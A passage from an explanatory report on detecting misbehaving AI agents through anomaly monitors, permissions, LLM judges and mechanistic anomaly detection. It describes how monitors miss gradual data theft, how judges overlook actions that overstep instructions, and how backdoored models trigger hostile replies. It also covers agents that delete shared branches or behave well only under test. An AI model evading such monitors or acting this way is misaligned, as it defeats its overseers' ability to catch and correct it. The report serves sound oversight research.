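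Despite the product's name, it is unclear how much of this detection depends on a learned baseline. The overview mentions statistical and machine-learning models that find outliers, but doesn't specify whether they learn what is normal for each agent. The categories describe known kinds of misconduct, and the check for rogue agents compares behaviour with a stated role. That check should work better for an invoice agent than for an office agent, whose role rules out very little.

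Google did test the part of the product that looks for sessions that waste tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for, on legitimate work that could easily cause false alarms. A lawyer with a stack of contracts can use as many tokens as someone deliberately running up a bill. The test used simulated legal reviews that included routine work, demanding work and deliberate misuse. Adding the new detector raised the share of misuse that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding work, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*.

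The second stage probably helps here, because the language model can read the whole exchange and see what the tokens were used for. But the product's other detectors may already have raised false alarms, since the reported result was only "no additional false alarms". The demanding sessions were legal reviews like the rest, so they tested heavy use more than new kinds of task.

### Measuring distance inside the model

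In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) monitored an agent's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. They were looking for silent failures, in which an agent doesn't complete its task but raises no error. In one example, an airline agent looks up a customer's details and politely hands the customer to a human without making the required reservation change.

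The monitor learns from trusted runs, meaning runs that an operator knows to have succeeded. Just before each action, it reads $d$ activations from the last layer of the model (4,096 of them for the main agent). For each activation $j$, it has already computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over all steps of the trusted runs. If $h_{t,j}$ is the value at step $t$, the score of that step is

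$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_{t,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

This is a kind of average distance from normal, measured in standard deviations. For example, four activations that were 0, 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their means would give a score of 1.5. Typical trusted steps score about 1. A run's score is the highest score among its steps, and the monitor raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold that the operator sets using the trusted runs.

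The main test used 660 runs in which an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small and old model, served simulated airline and retail customers. Only 64 runs succeeded, and these made up the entire normal class. The monitor left each of these runs out of the baseline when scoring it. The table compares the activations with other signals on the same runs.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.787 |
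| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls or text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Tool sequences absent from trusted runs | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from trusted runs | 0.551 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |

The monitor that used activations did best, but one that only counted steps came fairly close. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for transcript length, the activation monitor's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. In a separate comparison restricted to failures without tool errors, its AUROC was 0.624, not far above chance. So part of what the activation monitor detects is visible without looking inside the model.

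The signal based on unfamiliar tool sequences is the closest to a traditional anomaly monitor, and resembles the one that Forrest and colleagues used on sendmail. It did poorly here because an agent that gives up early may follow a familiar sequence and then stop. The language model did even worse, labeling 99% of the runs as failures. It had only the transcripts, whereas success depended on the final state of a database. Testing one model with one prompt also isn't a fair test of AI reviewers in general.

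Two results show how easily a baseline can pick up something other than failure. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones (AUROC 0.740 for length), but failed retail runs tended to be slightly shorter (0.456). A rule that treats long runs as suspicious would therefore help with airline runs but mislead on retail runs, though both are customer service. The text signal also depended on which model played the customer. On a smaller set of runs, its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with a different model. The activations were much less sensitive to this change.

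Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. Companies that rent a model over the internet normally lack that access, so they would have to rely on the text and on tool errors.

### Most alarms would still be false

Naagarajan and Streif also combined activations, text and tool errors by standardizing the three scores and adding them up. On an earlier set of 165 runs, 21 of them successful, the combined detector caught 63% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision depends on how often the agent fails, by the same formula as before:

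| False-positive rate | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.10 |

If one run in 10,000 were bad, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real at a 10% false-positive rate. The researchers conclude that a monitor like this should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. The test is also too small to show whether a stricter threshold would work, because with 21 successful runs, a single false alarm is a false-positive rate of nearly 5%.

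These figures are for failures rather than deliberate misbehaviour. A 5% failure rate is plausible for a working agent, but deliberate misbehaviour should be far rarer and may look quite different. Most of the failures in the study happened because the agent gave up, and only 11% contained an action that put the goal out of reach. If the operator checked only the booking, an office agent that booked the requested flight and also copied the payroll would count as successful, and its run could enter the trusted set and help define what is normal.

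There is some evidence that activations react to wrong actions as well as to giving up. On the smaller set of runs, their AUROC was 0.90 for failures in which the agent tried to change something and got it wrong, and 0.76 for those in which it gave up. In one case, the agent tried to exchange an order using a made-up order number. The text looked like a normal request, but the activations were highly unusual. Both figures are slightly inflated because the baseline included the successful runs being scored. An agent that invents an order number may also be in a very different internal state from one that carries out a theft competently.

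Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of an outdated baseline by changing the airline agent's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent and 0.793 for the changed agent with the old baseline. It recovered to 0.814 after the monitor learned a new baseline from the changed agent's successful runs. The drop is small enough to be chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for it. The agent also kept the same model, tools and kind of work, so this was a much milder change than a new type of task.

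### What the test sets leave out

| Detector | Legitimate runs in the test | Bad runs | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Clinic triage; procurement | Altered requests and tool responses | About 3%; about 6% |
| Advani | Business requests; harmless tool calls | Steps added by GPT-5 | About 10%; about 4% |
| TrajAD | 13 tasks in five domains | Errors inserted into good runs | Not reported |
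| Google's token detector | Routine and demanding legal reviews | Simulated waste of tokens | No increase on demanding work |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Successful airline and retail service | The agent's own failures | Set at 10% |

None of these false-positive rates was measured on unfamiliar legitimate work. A detector that flags 3% of ordinary clinic visits could also flag nearly all visits to a department that opened last week, and the published results would look the same. The tests of Advani's detector and TrajAD covered more varied work, but the training data already included that variety, so they didn't show how either detector handles new kinds of work.

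Naagarajan and Streif applied a baseline from one customer-service domain to the other, which comes close to testing novelty. On the larger set of runs, AUROC stayed close to its value within a single domain. They still warn that a baseline doesn't transfer cleanly between domains or stay valid when the agent changes, and they recommend learning a separate baseline for each deployment.

AUROC is a poor measure of this problem because it only compares runs with one another. Suppose legitimate airline runs score between 1.0 and 1.2, and the operator sets the threshold at 1.3. If legitimate retail runs score between 1.4 and 1.6 and failed ones between 1.7 and 1.9, the monitor has an AUROC of 1 on the retail runs but flags every legitimate one. The test with the out-of-date baseline has this limitation too, since it reports AUROC but not how many good runs crossed the old threshold.

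An operator with enough trusted retail runs could fix this by choosing a new threshold for retail. Naagarajan and Streif found that five trusted runs were enough to rank runs about as well as 21 did, but five are far too few to set a threshold that only 1% of legitimate runs should exceed. When an agent takes on a new kind of work, the operator has no trusted runs of that kind.

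## Does an agent's normal behaviour stay the same long enough to be learned?

An operator can collect trusted runs of a new kind of work and learn a baseline from them, but the baseline is useful only while the agent keeps behaving as it did in those runs. In one test on a power company's computers, a detector's false alarms on one machine rose from 68 in the first week to more than 3,000 in the ninth, after a software update. Updating the baseline can remove most of these alarms, but the monitor may then learn misbehaviour as normal too.

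### Kinds of drift

Concept drift is change over time in what counts as normal. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes four kinds by how the new pattern replaces the old one:

- Sudden drift happens at one moment, as when the office agent gets a new model overnight.
- Gradual drift happens as a new pattern becomes more common. The old and new patterns coexist for a while, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) explains. The office agent might book some trips on a new website and the rest on the old one.
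- Incremental drift passes through many small steps with no clear boundary, as when staff edit an agent's instructions a little every week.
- Recurrent drift brings back an earlier pattern, such as the work of closing the annual accounts.

Gradual drift is hard to recognize at first because, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out, the first few examples of a new pattern are easily mistaken for random noise. An agent's first few thefts could be mistaken for noise too. Recurrent drift is a problem for monitors that keep only recent data. For example, a monitor that keeps only the last 30 days of data will flag work on the annual accounts every year.

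### What changes an agent's behaviour

| Change | Usual kind of drift | Is there a logged event? |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Sudden | Yes, unless a supplier updates the model without notice |
| New prompt or settings | Sudden, or incremental after many edits | Yes |
| New tool | Sudden, or gradual as its use spreads | Yes, though a supplier may later change how the tool works |
| Memory that the agent builds up | Incremental | Partly: the system can log each saved note, but not its effect |
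| Different mix of tasks | Gradual or recurrent | Usually not |

The size of the change also matters. Naagarajan and Streif's out-of-date baseline lost little accuracy when only the randomness of the agent's word choices changed, but a new model may do the same task quite differently.

Changes in an agent's normal behaviour are easier to handle when a logged event explains them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends showing anomalies alongside deployments and changes to models or settings, so that staff can trace a burst of alarms to its cause. A company can also start collecting new baseline data when such an event occurs. If the log doesn't explain a change, the monitor has to infer it from the agent's behaviour, which is also the monitor's only evidence of misbehaviour.

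### Can a baseline keep up with an agent that keeps doing new things?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. In anomaly-based oversight, the products would be the agent's runs and the observer would be the monitor. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting product $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$.

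The system is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a less predictable product further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T).$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given product easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

A baseline frozen at time $t$ must fall behind such a system because its predictions of later runs keep getting worse, though the error could grow by smaller and smaller amounts and never reach the alarm threshold. A baseline that keeps learning may keep up, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. If $\ell(t,T) = T - t$, the error on the next run is always 1. If $\ell(t,T) = 2T - t$, the system is still novel and learnable, and learning still reduces the error on any given future run, but the error on the next run is $t + 2$, which grows forever.

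Hughes and colleagues give two examples of systems that are not open-ended. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the static. A monitor can learn to ignore random variation in an agent's wording in the same way. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the system is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. When an office agent receives a kind of task unrelated to its earlier ones, its monitor has the same problem, however much data the monitor already has.

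Whether real agents are open-ended is debatable. Hughes and colleagues argued that models trained on fixed data are not, because an observer who could model the data would eventually stop being surprised. But they accepted that such a model can seem open-ended to an observer with limited memory if the subject is broad enough, and that their argument is weaker when the model receives new context. A monitor with a 30-day memory is such an observer, and an office agent receives new context every day in the form of requests and documents.

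Whether an agent keeps producing new behaviour also depends on how long it is observed. An agent called AdA, for example, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its novelty began to level off after about a month. An operator therefore needs to know only whether new kinds of work arrive faster than the monitor can learn them, not whether the agent will produce surprises forever.

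### Updating a baseline with human help

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built a system called OWAD that updates neural-network anomaly detectors. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each anomaly score into a probability, based on where the score falls among those of known normal data.
2. It compares the distributions of old and new scores. To see whether a difference could be chance, it shuffles the old and new data many times and measures the difference each time.
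3. If normal behaviour seems to have shifted, it looks for a small set of new examples that, together with old ones that are still valid, reproduces the new distribution. A person checks the new examples and removes any real anomalies.
4. It trains the detector on what remains, while limiting changes to the parts of the network that matter most for old behaviour that is still normal.

The third step needs a person because the detector can't tell new normal behaviour from real anomalies.

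Han and colleagues tested OWAD for 18 weeks on the logs of a Chinese power company's control system. The table shows the number of false alarms on three representative machines.

| Machine | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original baseline | Week 18, baseline updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Machine B drifted gradually as its number of users and its use of a file-transfer service changed. Machine C changed suddenly when a system update altered the order in which its services ran. A log of updates would have alerted the operator to the change in C but not to the drift in B. On machine A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, yet OWAD's test detected no significant shift, so a change too small for a statistical test to detect can still create a lot of extra work.

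The power company's logs contained no known attacks, so this test couldn't show whether the updated detector missed more attacks. A test on a supercomputer's logs did measure missed anomalies. At the first check after training, OWAD cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and misses from 135 to 120. Retraining on old and new data with the same amount of human labelling cut false alarms only to 2,238 and raised misses to 233, so a poor update method can make a detector miss more anomalies.

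### Updating without human help

*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to avoid the need for human labels. The system monitors a computer by recording which programs start other programs, use files or exchange data over the network. It processes these records in 15-minute windows and can update its model after each one.

Continual updating worked very badly by itself. On six sets of records containing simulated attacks, it produced an average of 340 false alarms per set, out of about 690 windows, and its precision was 0.018. The full METANOIA system averaged 6.7 false alarms and a precision of 0.43. It caught 95% of attack windows, slightly fewer than the 100% caught by continual updating alone.

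One problem with simple updating is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Familiar work can then set off alarms again. The usual remedy is to keep training the network on old examples, but this leads to what Ying and colleagues call the discrimination paradox. The remedy requires a way to tell which examples are harmless, and a system that already had one wouldn't need a detector.

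METANOIA avoids this problem by tracking where information comes from. Network connections start with a suspicion score of 1, and programs and files start with 0. A program that reads from a suspicious source inherits most of its suspicion and can pass it on. Unusual programs with low scores are added to a pool of examples for rehearsal. The rest go through another filter, which raises an alarm if the events connected to them are erratic, varied and long-lasting.

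The pool stayed free of attacks in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the records left out the creation of new programs, so suspicion couldn't spread properly and 12 attack-related items entered the pool.

This approach might not suit a general agent. The office agent reads emails and websites all day, and much of its legitimate new behaviour would therefore look suspicious and never enter the pool. Misbehaviour that came from the agent's own model, rather than from anything it had read, could look harmless and become part of the baseline. The tests also lasted only about six to ten days each, and METANOIA still raises false alarms at first when a user's working environment changes.

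### Learning normal behaviour slowly and attacks quickly

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for groups of AI agents that message one another. The part that recognizes attacks learns ten times as fast as the part that tracks normal behaviour, because attackers may change tactics quickly while legitimate work usually changes more slowly. The slower part keeps a moving average of normal behaviour and a boundary that contains 95% of past normal examples. It also uses a small language model to rate how normal recent messages look.

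OpenEvoShield was tested over 100 simulated rounds of work in which both attacks and normal behaviour changed. In the last 30 rounds, it had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, compared with 9.2% for GUARDIAN, a rival trained only once. But GUARDIAN's rate was already higher in the first 30 rounds, at 6.4% compared with 3.5%. OpenEvoShield's rate then rose by 37% and GUARDIAN's by 44%, so better adaptation doesn't explain most of the final gap.

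Tests that remove parts of the system give better evidence that updating helps. The final false-positive rate was 14.5% without the part that tracks normal behaviour and 8.5% with equal learning rates. However, the moving average may not explain much of the improvement. At the paper's learning rates, it would move less than 4% of the way towards a new norm in 100 rounds, so the language model's ratings may matter more.

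In one case that resembles the problem with general agents, legitimate agents received two new tools just as another agent began an attack. OpenEvoShield kept its false-positive rate below 4.2%, while a simpler system with a single learning rate reached 18.3% and missed the attack.

Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the monitor works. The part that recognizes attacks also learns from the correct answer after each round, which a real operator wouldn't have.

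### The updating dilemma

A monitor whose baseline updates slowly flags legitimate changes, while one whose baseline updates quickly can come to treat gradual misbehaviour as normal. The invoice agent from the first section opens an average of 40 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean, or 55 files. In one scenario, a new model legitimately opens 70 files an hour from its first day. In the other, the agent is stealing data and raises its rate by one file an hour every four days, so it reaches 70 after 120 days.

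The monitor learns from 30 days of data, and the company changes the model every 60 days.

| Baseline | Legitimate jump to 70 files | Theft that grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Flags nearly every hour from then on | Flags a typical hour from about day 60 |
| Last 30 days | Flags a typical hour for two days, then becomes too tolerant | Never flags a typical hour |
| Relearned after each new model | Has no finished baseline for 30 of every 60 days | Never flags a typical hour |

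The rolling baseline misses the theft because its average rises as the theft grows. In a typical hour, the file count is only about four above the average of the previous 30 days, which is less than one standard deviation.

For 30 days after the legitimate jump, the monitor's data come from two different models, and the mixture has a standard deviation of up to 16. Around day 20, it would take about 105 files in an hour to raise an alarm, compared with 85 once the baseline has settled. If a new model arrives every 60 days, the monitor's data are mixed half the time.

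AWS warns that if the baseline is fixed at deployment, every day will eventually look anomalous. It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. This reduces false alarms, but it means the agents that change most are compared with the shortest history. With a seven-day window, the thief's file count would be only one above the average.

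Generality probably makes the dilemma worse, because a broad agent has more parts that can change. Suppose each tool changes every 300 days, the changes are evenly spaced, and the monitor relearns its baseline for 30 days after each one. With two tools, a change comes every 150 days, so the monitor has a finished baseline 80% of the time. With ten tools, a change comes every 30 days, and the monitor never has a finished baseline. Keeping a separate baseline for each tool would help, since a change to the calendar tool needn't affect the baseline for payments.

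### Can operators avoid the dilemma?

Operators could keep a frozen reference set alongside the rolling baseline and compare the two. The comparison would expose the slow theft within about a month, because an average over hundreds of hours is precise enough to reveal a rise of four files. It would also expose legitimate changes, but staff would need to explain each change only once instead of investigating an alarm for every run.

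Reference data can greatly affect how many false alarms a detector raises. Ying and colleagues tested KAIROS, which uses a few days of reference data to judge how rare an event is. When they used April 2–4 as the reference period instead of April 3–5, its false alarms rose from 1 to 95. A general agent's reference data would probably need to cover much more than three days.

Another option is to require a person to confirm each update, as OWAD does. For one machine at the power company, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, and an operator needed about half an hour to label and explain them. Even if an agent changed every month, this would take far less time than investigating thousands of alarms. But OWAD selects examples that explain a shift in anomaly scores, so the reviewer may never see misbehaviour that doesn't affect the scores. The reviewer can also be wrong, and Han and colleagues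 left the effects of mistaken labels and deliberate attacks to future work.

Companies could also learn a new model's baseline from test runs before they release it. With 30 copies working through old tasks, this could take one day instead of 30. The same method works for new prompts and tools, but it can't cover tasks that nobody has assigned yet or memories that the agent hasn't formed.

Someone would still have to check the test runs, because any misbehaviour in them would become part of the model's baseline. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would be less of a problem here. Its baseline would include only good behaviour, so later misbehaviour might stand out.

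It may also help to model something that changes more slowly than the agent's actions, which is how Google's Facade could still work with a year-old detection model. For an agent, the relationship between a task and the steps it requires might be stable enough. An agent may open more files after its underlying model is replaced, but it should still look up the purchase order before paying an invoice.

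## Which information separates novelty from misbehaviour?

An anomaly alarm shows that an agent has done something new, so an operator needs other information to tell whether it has done something wrong. For this reason, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose a two-layer monitor in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. The first layer detects inputs unlike the system's training data. The second shows a human operator what is happening inside the system, so that they can distinguish a failure from a successful adaptation to new circumstances. The paper doesn't test the monitor.

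An operator could also look for the explanation outside the system, in the agent's identity and task, its permissions, or the meaning of its action given what the user asked for.

### Identity and assigned task

*Detecting Shadow AI* reports a controlled test in which behaviour alone was not enough to identify unauthorised AI agents. The paper divides the traces a program leaves into behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and identity, such as the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if their behaviour traces are the same but their identity traces differ. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same verdict, so if only one is an agent, it will misclassify one of them.

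The researchers built three such pairs. In one, a Python script contacted Anthropic's servers every five seconds and sent a harmless command to an open command prompt each time. Its twin was the same script, except that it contacted a public index of Python packages. The test had 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs, including the three twins, and the researchers ran it five times. The table shows what each detector flagged in most runs.

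| Detector | Agents (of 12) | Twins (of 3) | Other harmless programs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags script interpreters that have a secure web connection and run commands | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Flags any program that does so | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Combines behaviour with identity | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row overstates that detector's accuracy, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the same programs. The two behavioural rules were also crude, and neither learned a baseline. A better rule might use, for instance, how quickly a command follows a reply from the remote service. But if two programs behaved identically except for the service they contacted, no rule could separate them without knowing which service that was.

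The test checked whether a program was an unauthorised agent, not whether an agent was misbehaving. An approved office agent has the same identity whether it is paying an invoice or stealing the payroll. For the salary files, the relevant identity is the recipient's, so a list of the company's registered advisers would help more than the agent's name.

Checking identity took only about 0.15 seconds per scan, but it relied on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 service addresses that someone has to keep up to date. The detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It also stopped recognising connections to providers that share network addresses with other services, because it identified those connections from the computer's temporary record of recent name lookups. In a separate test, 12 agents kept such connections open for six minutes, and the detector couldn't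 identify any of them after 295 seconds.

Knowing the task lets a monitor use a conditional baseline, but each task then needs its own history. Suppose an operator wants 300 legitimate runs before setting a threshold. If the office agent does a task once a month, collecting them would take 25 years. If 50 departments have similar agents doing the same task, pooling their records would cut this to six months. Peer baselines therefore help when work is rare for one agent but common across the company, as they did for employees in Google's Facade, though not when the work is new to everyone.

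The task record can also mislead the monitor when agents delegate work. In Claude Code, one agent can pass part of a job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. Anything the first agent asks for then looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the work, while it can still be compared with the user's own request. A monitor with a baseline for each task would need a similar safeguard, because otherwise the first agent could in effect choose the second agent's baseline.

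### Declared permissions

With declared permissions, the monitor checks whether an action is allowed, however unusual it is. If the office agent is allowed to book travel but not to open the payroll table, its first booking raises no alarm, and its attempts to open the table fail however often it repeats them. Nobody can get the monitor to accept theft by introducing it gradually, because the permissions don't change with the agent's behaviour.

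OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands without network access. It needs approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. An AI reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven.

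If the reviewer was always right and nothing inside the sandbox was harmful, the permissions alone had a false-positive rate of 7.1% and a precision of 1%. That is no better than the anomaly detectors built for agents. A permission system raises false alarms when nobody thought to allow a legitimate action, whereas an anomaly monitor raises them when legitimate work is missing from its baseline.

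Frequent interruptions also lead people to loosen permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything the user can, this removes most of the sandbox's protection. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

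Strict permissions would make an agent easier to oversee, partly by making it less general. An office agent without network access, for example, can't book a flight. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Permissions are least useful when the same action can be right or wrong. The office agent's job includes sending files to outsiders, so a rule against doing so would stop files going to the pension adviser as well as to the thief. Even permission to read files can be risky. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read them without further review because reading changes nothing, but an agent has to read the payroll before it can leak it. Separate permissions for each task would help, for example by opening the payroll table only during payroll work. But someone would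 have to write them, and a general agent often receives requests that nobody has planned for.

### The meaning of the action

A language model can read the user's request and judge whether an action serves it. This is not anomaly detection, because the model doesn't compare the action with a baseline of normal behaviour. It can therefore approve an action that no agent has taken before and reject one that agents take every day.

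Anthropic tested its judge in Claude Code with different information and chose a version that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is fairly direct evidence that seeing the user's request helps a monitor clear legitimate work. However, the judge did worse on actions that went beyond the user's instructions when it could also read the agent's own comments and the results of its tool calls.

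Both companies have published error rates for their judges.

| Judge | Test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% of legitimate calls blocked |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that overstepped instructions | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from the test of permission prompts | 11% missed |
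| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% rejected |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that overstepped instructions | 9.7% missed |

The companies tested their own products. The highest miss rate comes from the smallest set, which is also the only one made up of real misbehaviour. The 0.9% figure is based on the assumption that the user's approval is correct, which is doubtful because Anthropic found that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. Some of the actions that Codex's judge rejected may have deserved rejection.

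A false-positive rate of 0.4% looks far better than the 3% to 10% of the anomaly detectors, but it applies to each tool call instead of each run. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of 26 calls would be

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 10\%.$$

At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions contained a block, though some of these were presumably justified.

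Judging an action against a request is much harder when the request is vague. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The attempted deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent went beyond the request.

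BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of such cases, covering 253 actions from tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Claude Code failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, and it blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses never reached the judge, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review. Among the kinds of action that the judge reviews, Claude Code still allowed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These aren't typical error rates, because the testers chose hard cases and another AI model labelled the actions, with human verification. But they suggest that the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how precisely people say what they want.

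Context can make up for some of this vagueness. After outside testers found attacks that the judge missed, Anthropic gave it more context, including whether a code repository is public or private. An upload that is routine when the repository is private can be a leak when it is public, so the missing information, as with the twin scripts, was about the destination. The miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic made other changes too.

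### Unusual reasons inside the model

The last kind of information comes from the model's internal computations. Naagarajan and Streif used a model's activations to detect failed tasks, but researchers have also hoped to use activations to learn why a model produced an output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes looking for outliers in how a model handles an input rather than in the input itself. If this worked, it would flag a familiar request that the model handled for a new reason, but not a strange request that it handled in the normal way.

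In Christiano's example, an AI predicts what the cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, a thief might take it and tamper with the cameras so that the picture stays the same. A monitor that checked only the predicted picture would find nothing wrong, but the reason for the picture would have changed.

In a simplified version of the method, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, which have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ in the training data. The operator doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set of reasons $S$ is then "plausibly good" if

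$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

For each new case, the monitor searches for the plausibly good set that explains least well why the diamond appears safe, and raises an alarm if that set fails to explain it.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Among training cases in which the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it in 97%, a lock stopped the thief in 2.5%, and someone tampered with the cameras in 0.5%. A plausibly good set can leave out the tampering cases but not the lock cases, so the monitor flags tampering and accepts the lock. If the AI invents a better defence that never occurred in training, a plausibly good set can leave that out too, so the monitor flags it.

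Christiano acknowledged that the method might treat a "novel creative solution" as suspiciously as tampering. A general agent would probably have new reasons for its actions as well as new actions, and it would then be hard to tell harmless new reasons from harmful ones, just as it is with actions.

He suggested a possible solution that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A new but honest defence keeps the diamond safe, and this common cause makes both sensors give the right reading. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. A monitor could accept new reasons for the readings if they work through the common cause, and flag the rest. When he wrote, however, ARC had mostly set this idea aside and didn't yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour.

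### Did experiments separate new inputs from new reasons?

Later experiments used simpler substitutes for such explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), working at the research group EleutherAI, trained two language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned someone with a name from an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from a "Bob" group, such as one that got sums wrong in a consistent way. The detectors had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule.

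The detectors were trained on easy questions with four Alice names, then tested on hard questions with 12 other Alice names and 12 Bob names. Both kinds of test question were therefore new, but the faulty rule applied only to the Bob questions, so the Alice questions were examples of benign novelty. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
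|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Judging populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some detectors separated the two almost perfectly in arithmetic but often did little better than chance on other tasks. No detector worked well for every task and both models. In the population task, the balance of true and false answers also differed drastically between the easy and hard questions, which the researchers hadn't intended.

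Detectors did worse overall on Llama, the more capable model. Two models are too few to show whether greater capability generally makes this kind of oversight harder too, and Llama had also learned the faulty rules less thoroughly on some tasks, which left less to detect.

In an earlier version of the test, every correct answer went with the name "Alice" and every faulty one with "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. When the test used more names, a standard detector did worse or no better on every task except one. It had probably succeeded earlier partly by detecting novelty in the input, which mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to ignore.

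One detector counted internal features that had never been active in the trusted data. Its performance across tasks and model layers had a correlation of 0.99 with that of a more sophisticated measure of distance from normal activations, so the sophisticated measure may also have been responding largely to unfamiliarity. An earlier report on this research, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that none of the methods designed to use information about mechanisms consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations.

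Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, took a different approach. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and measured how much less likely each copy was to give the original output. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the alterations should affect both in similar ways. Let $\ell_x$ be the list of these measurements for a new input $x$, and $\ell_{z_i}$ the list for the $i$th of $n$ trusted examples. The score is the average correlation,

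$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i}),$$

and a low score is suspicious.

In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four methods based on activations. A version that compares many inputs at once also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in arithmetic. But the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and there was only one name of each kind, so the result doesn't show that the method can tell a faulty rule from a harder question or a new name.

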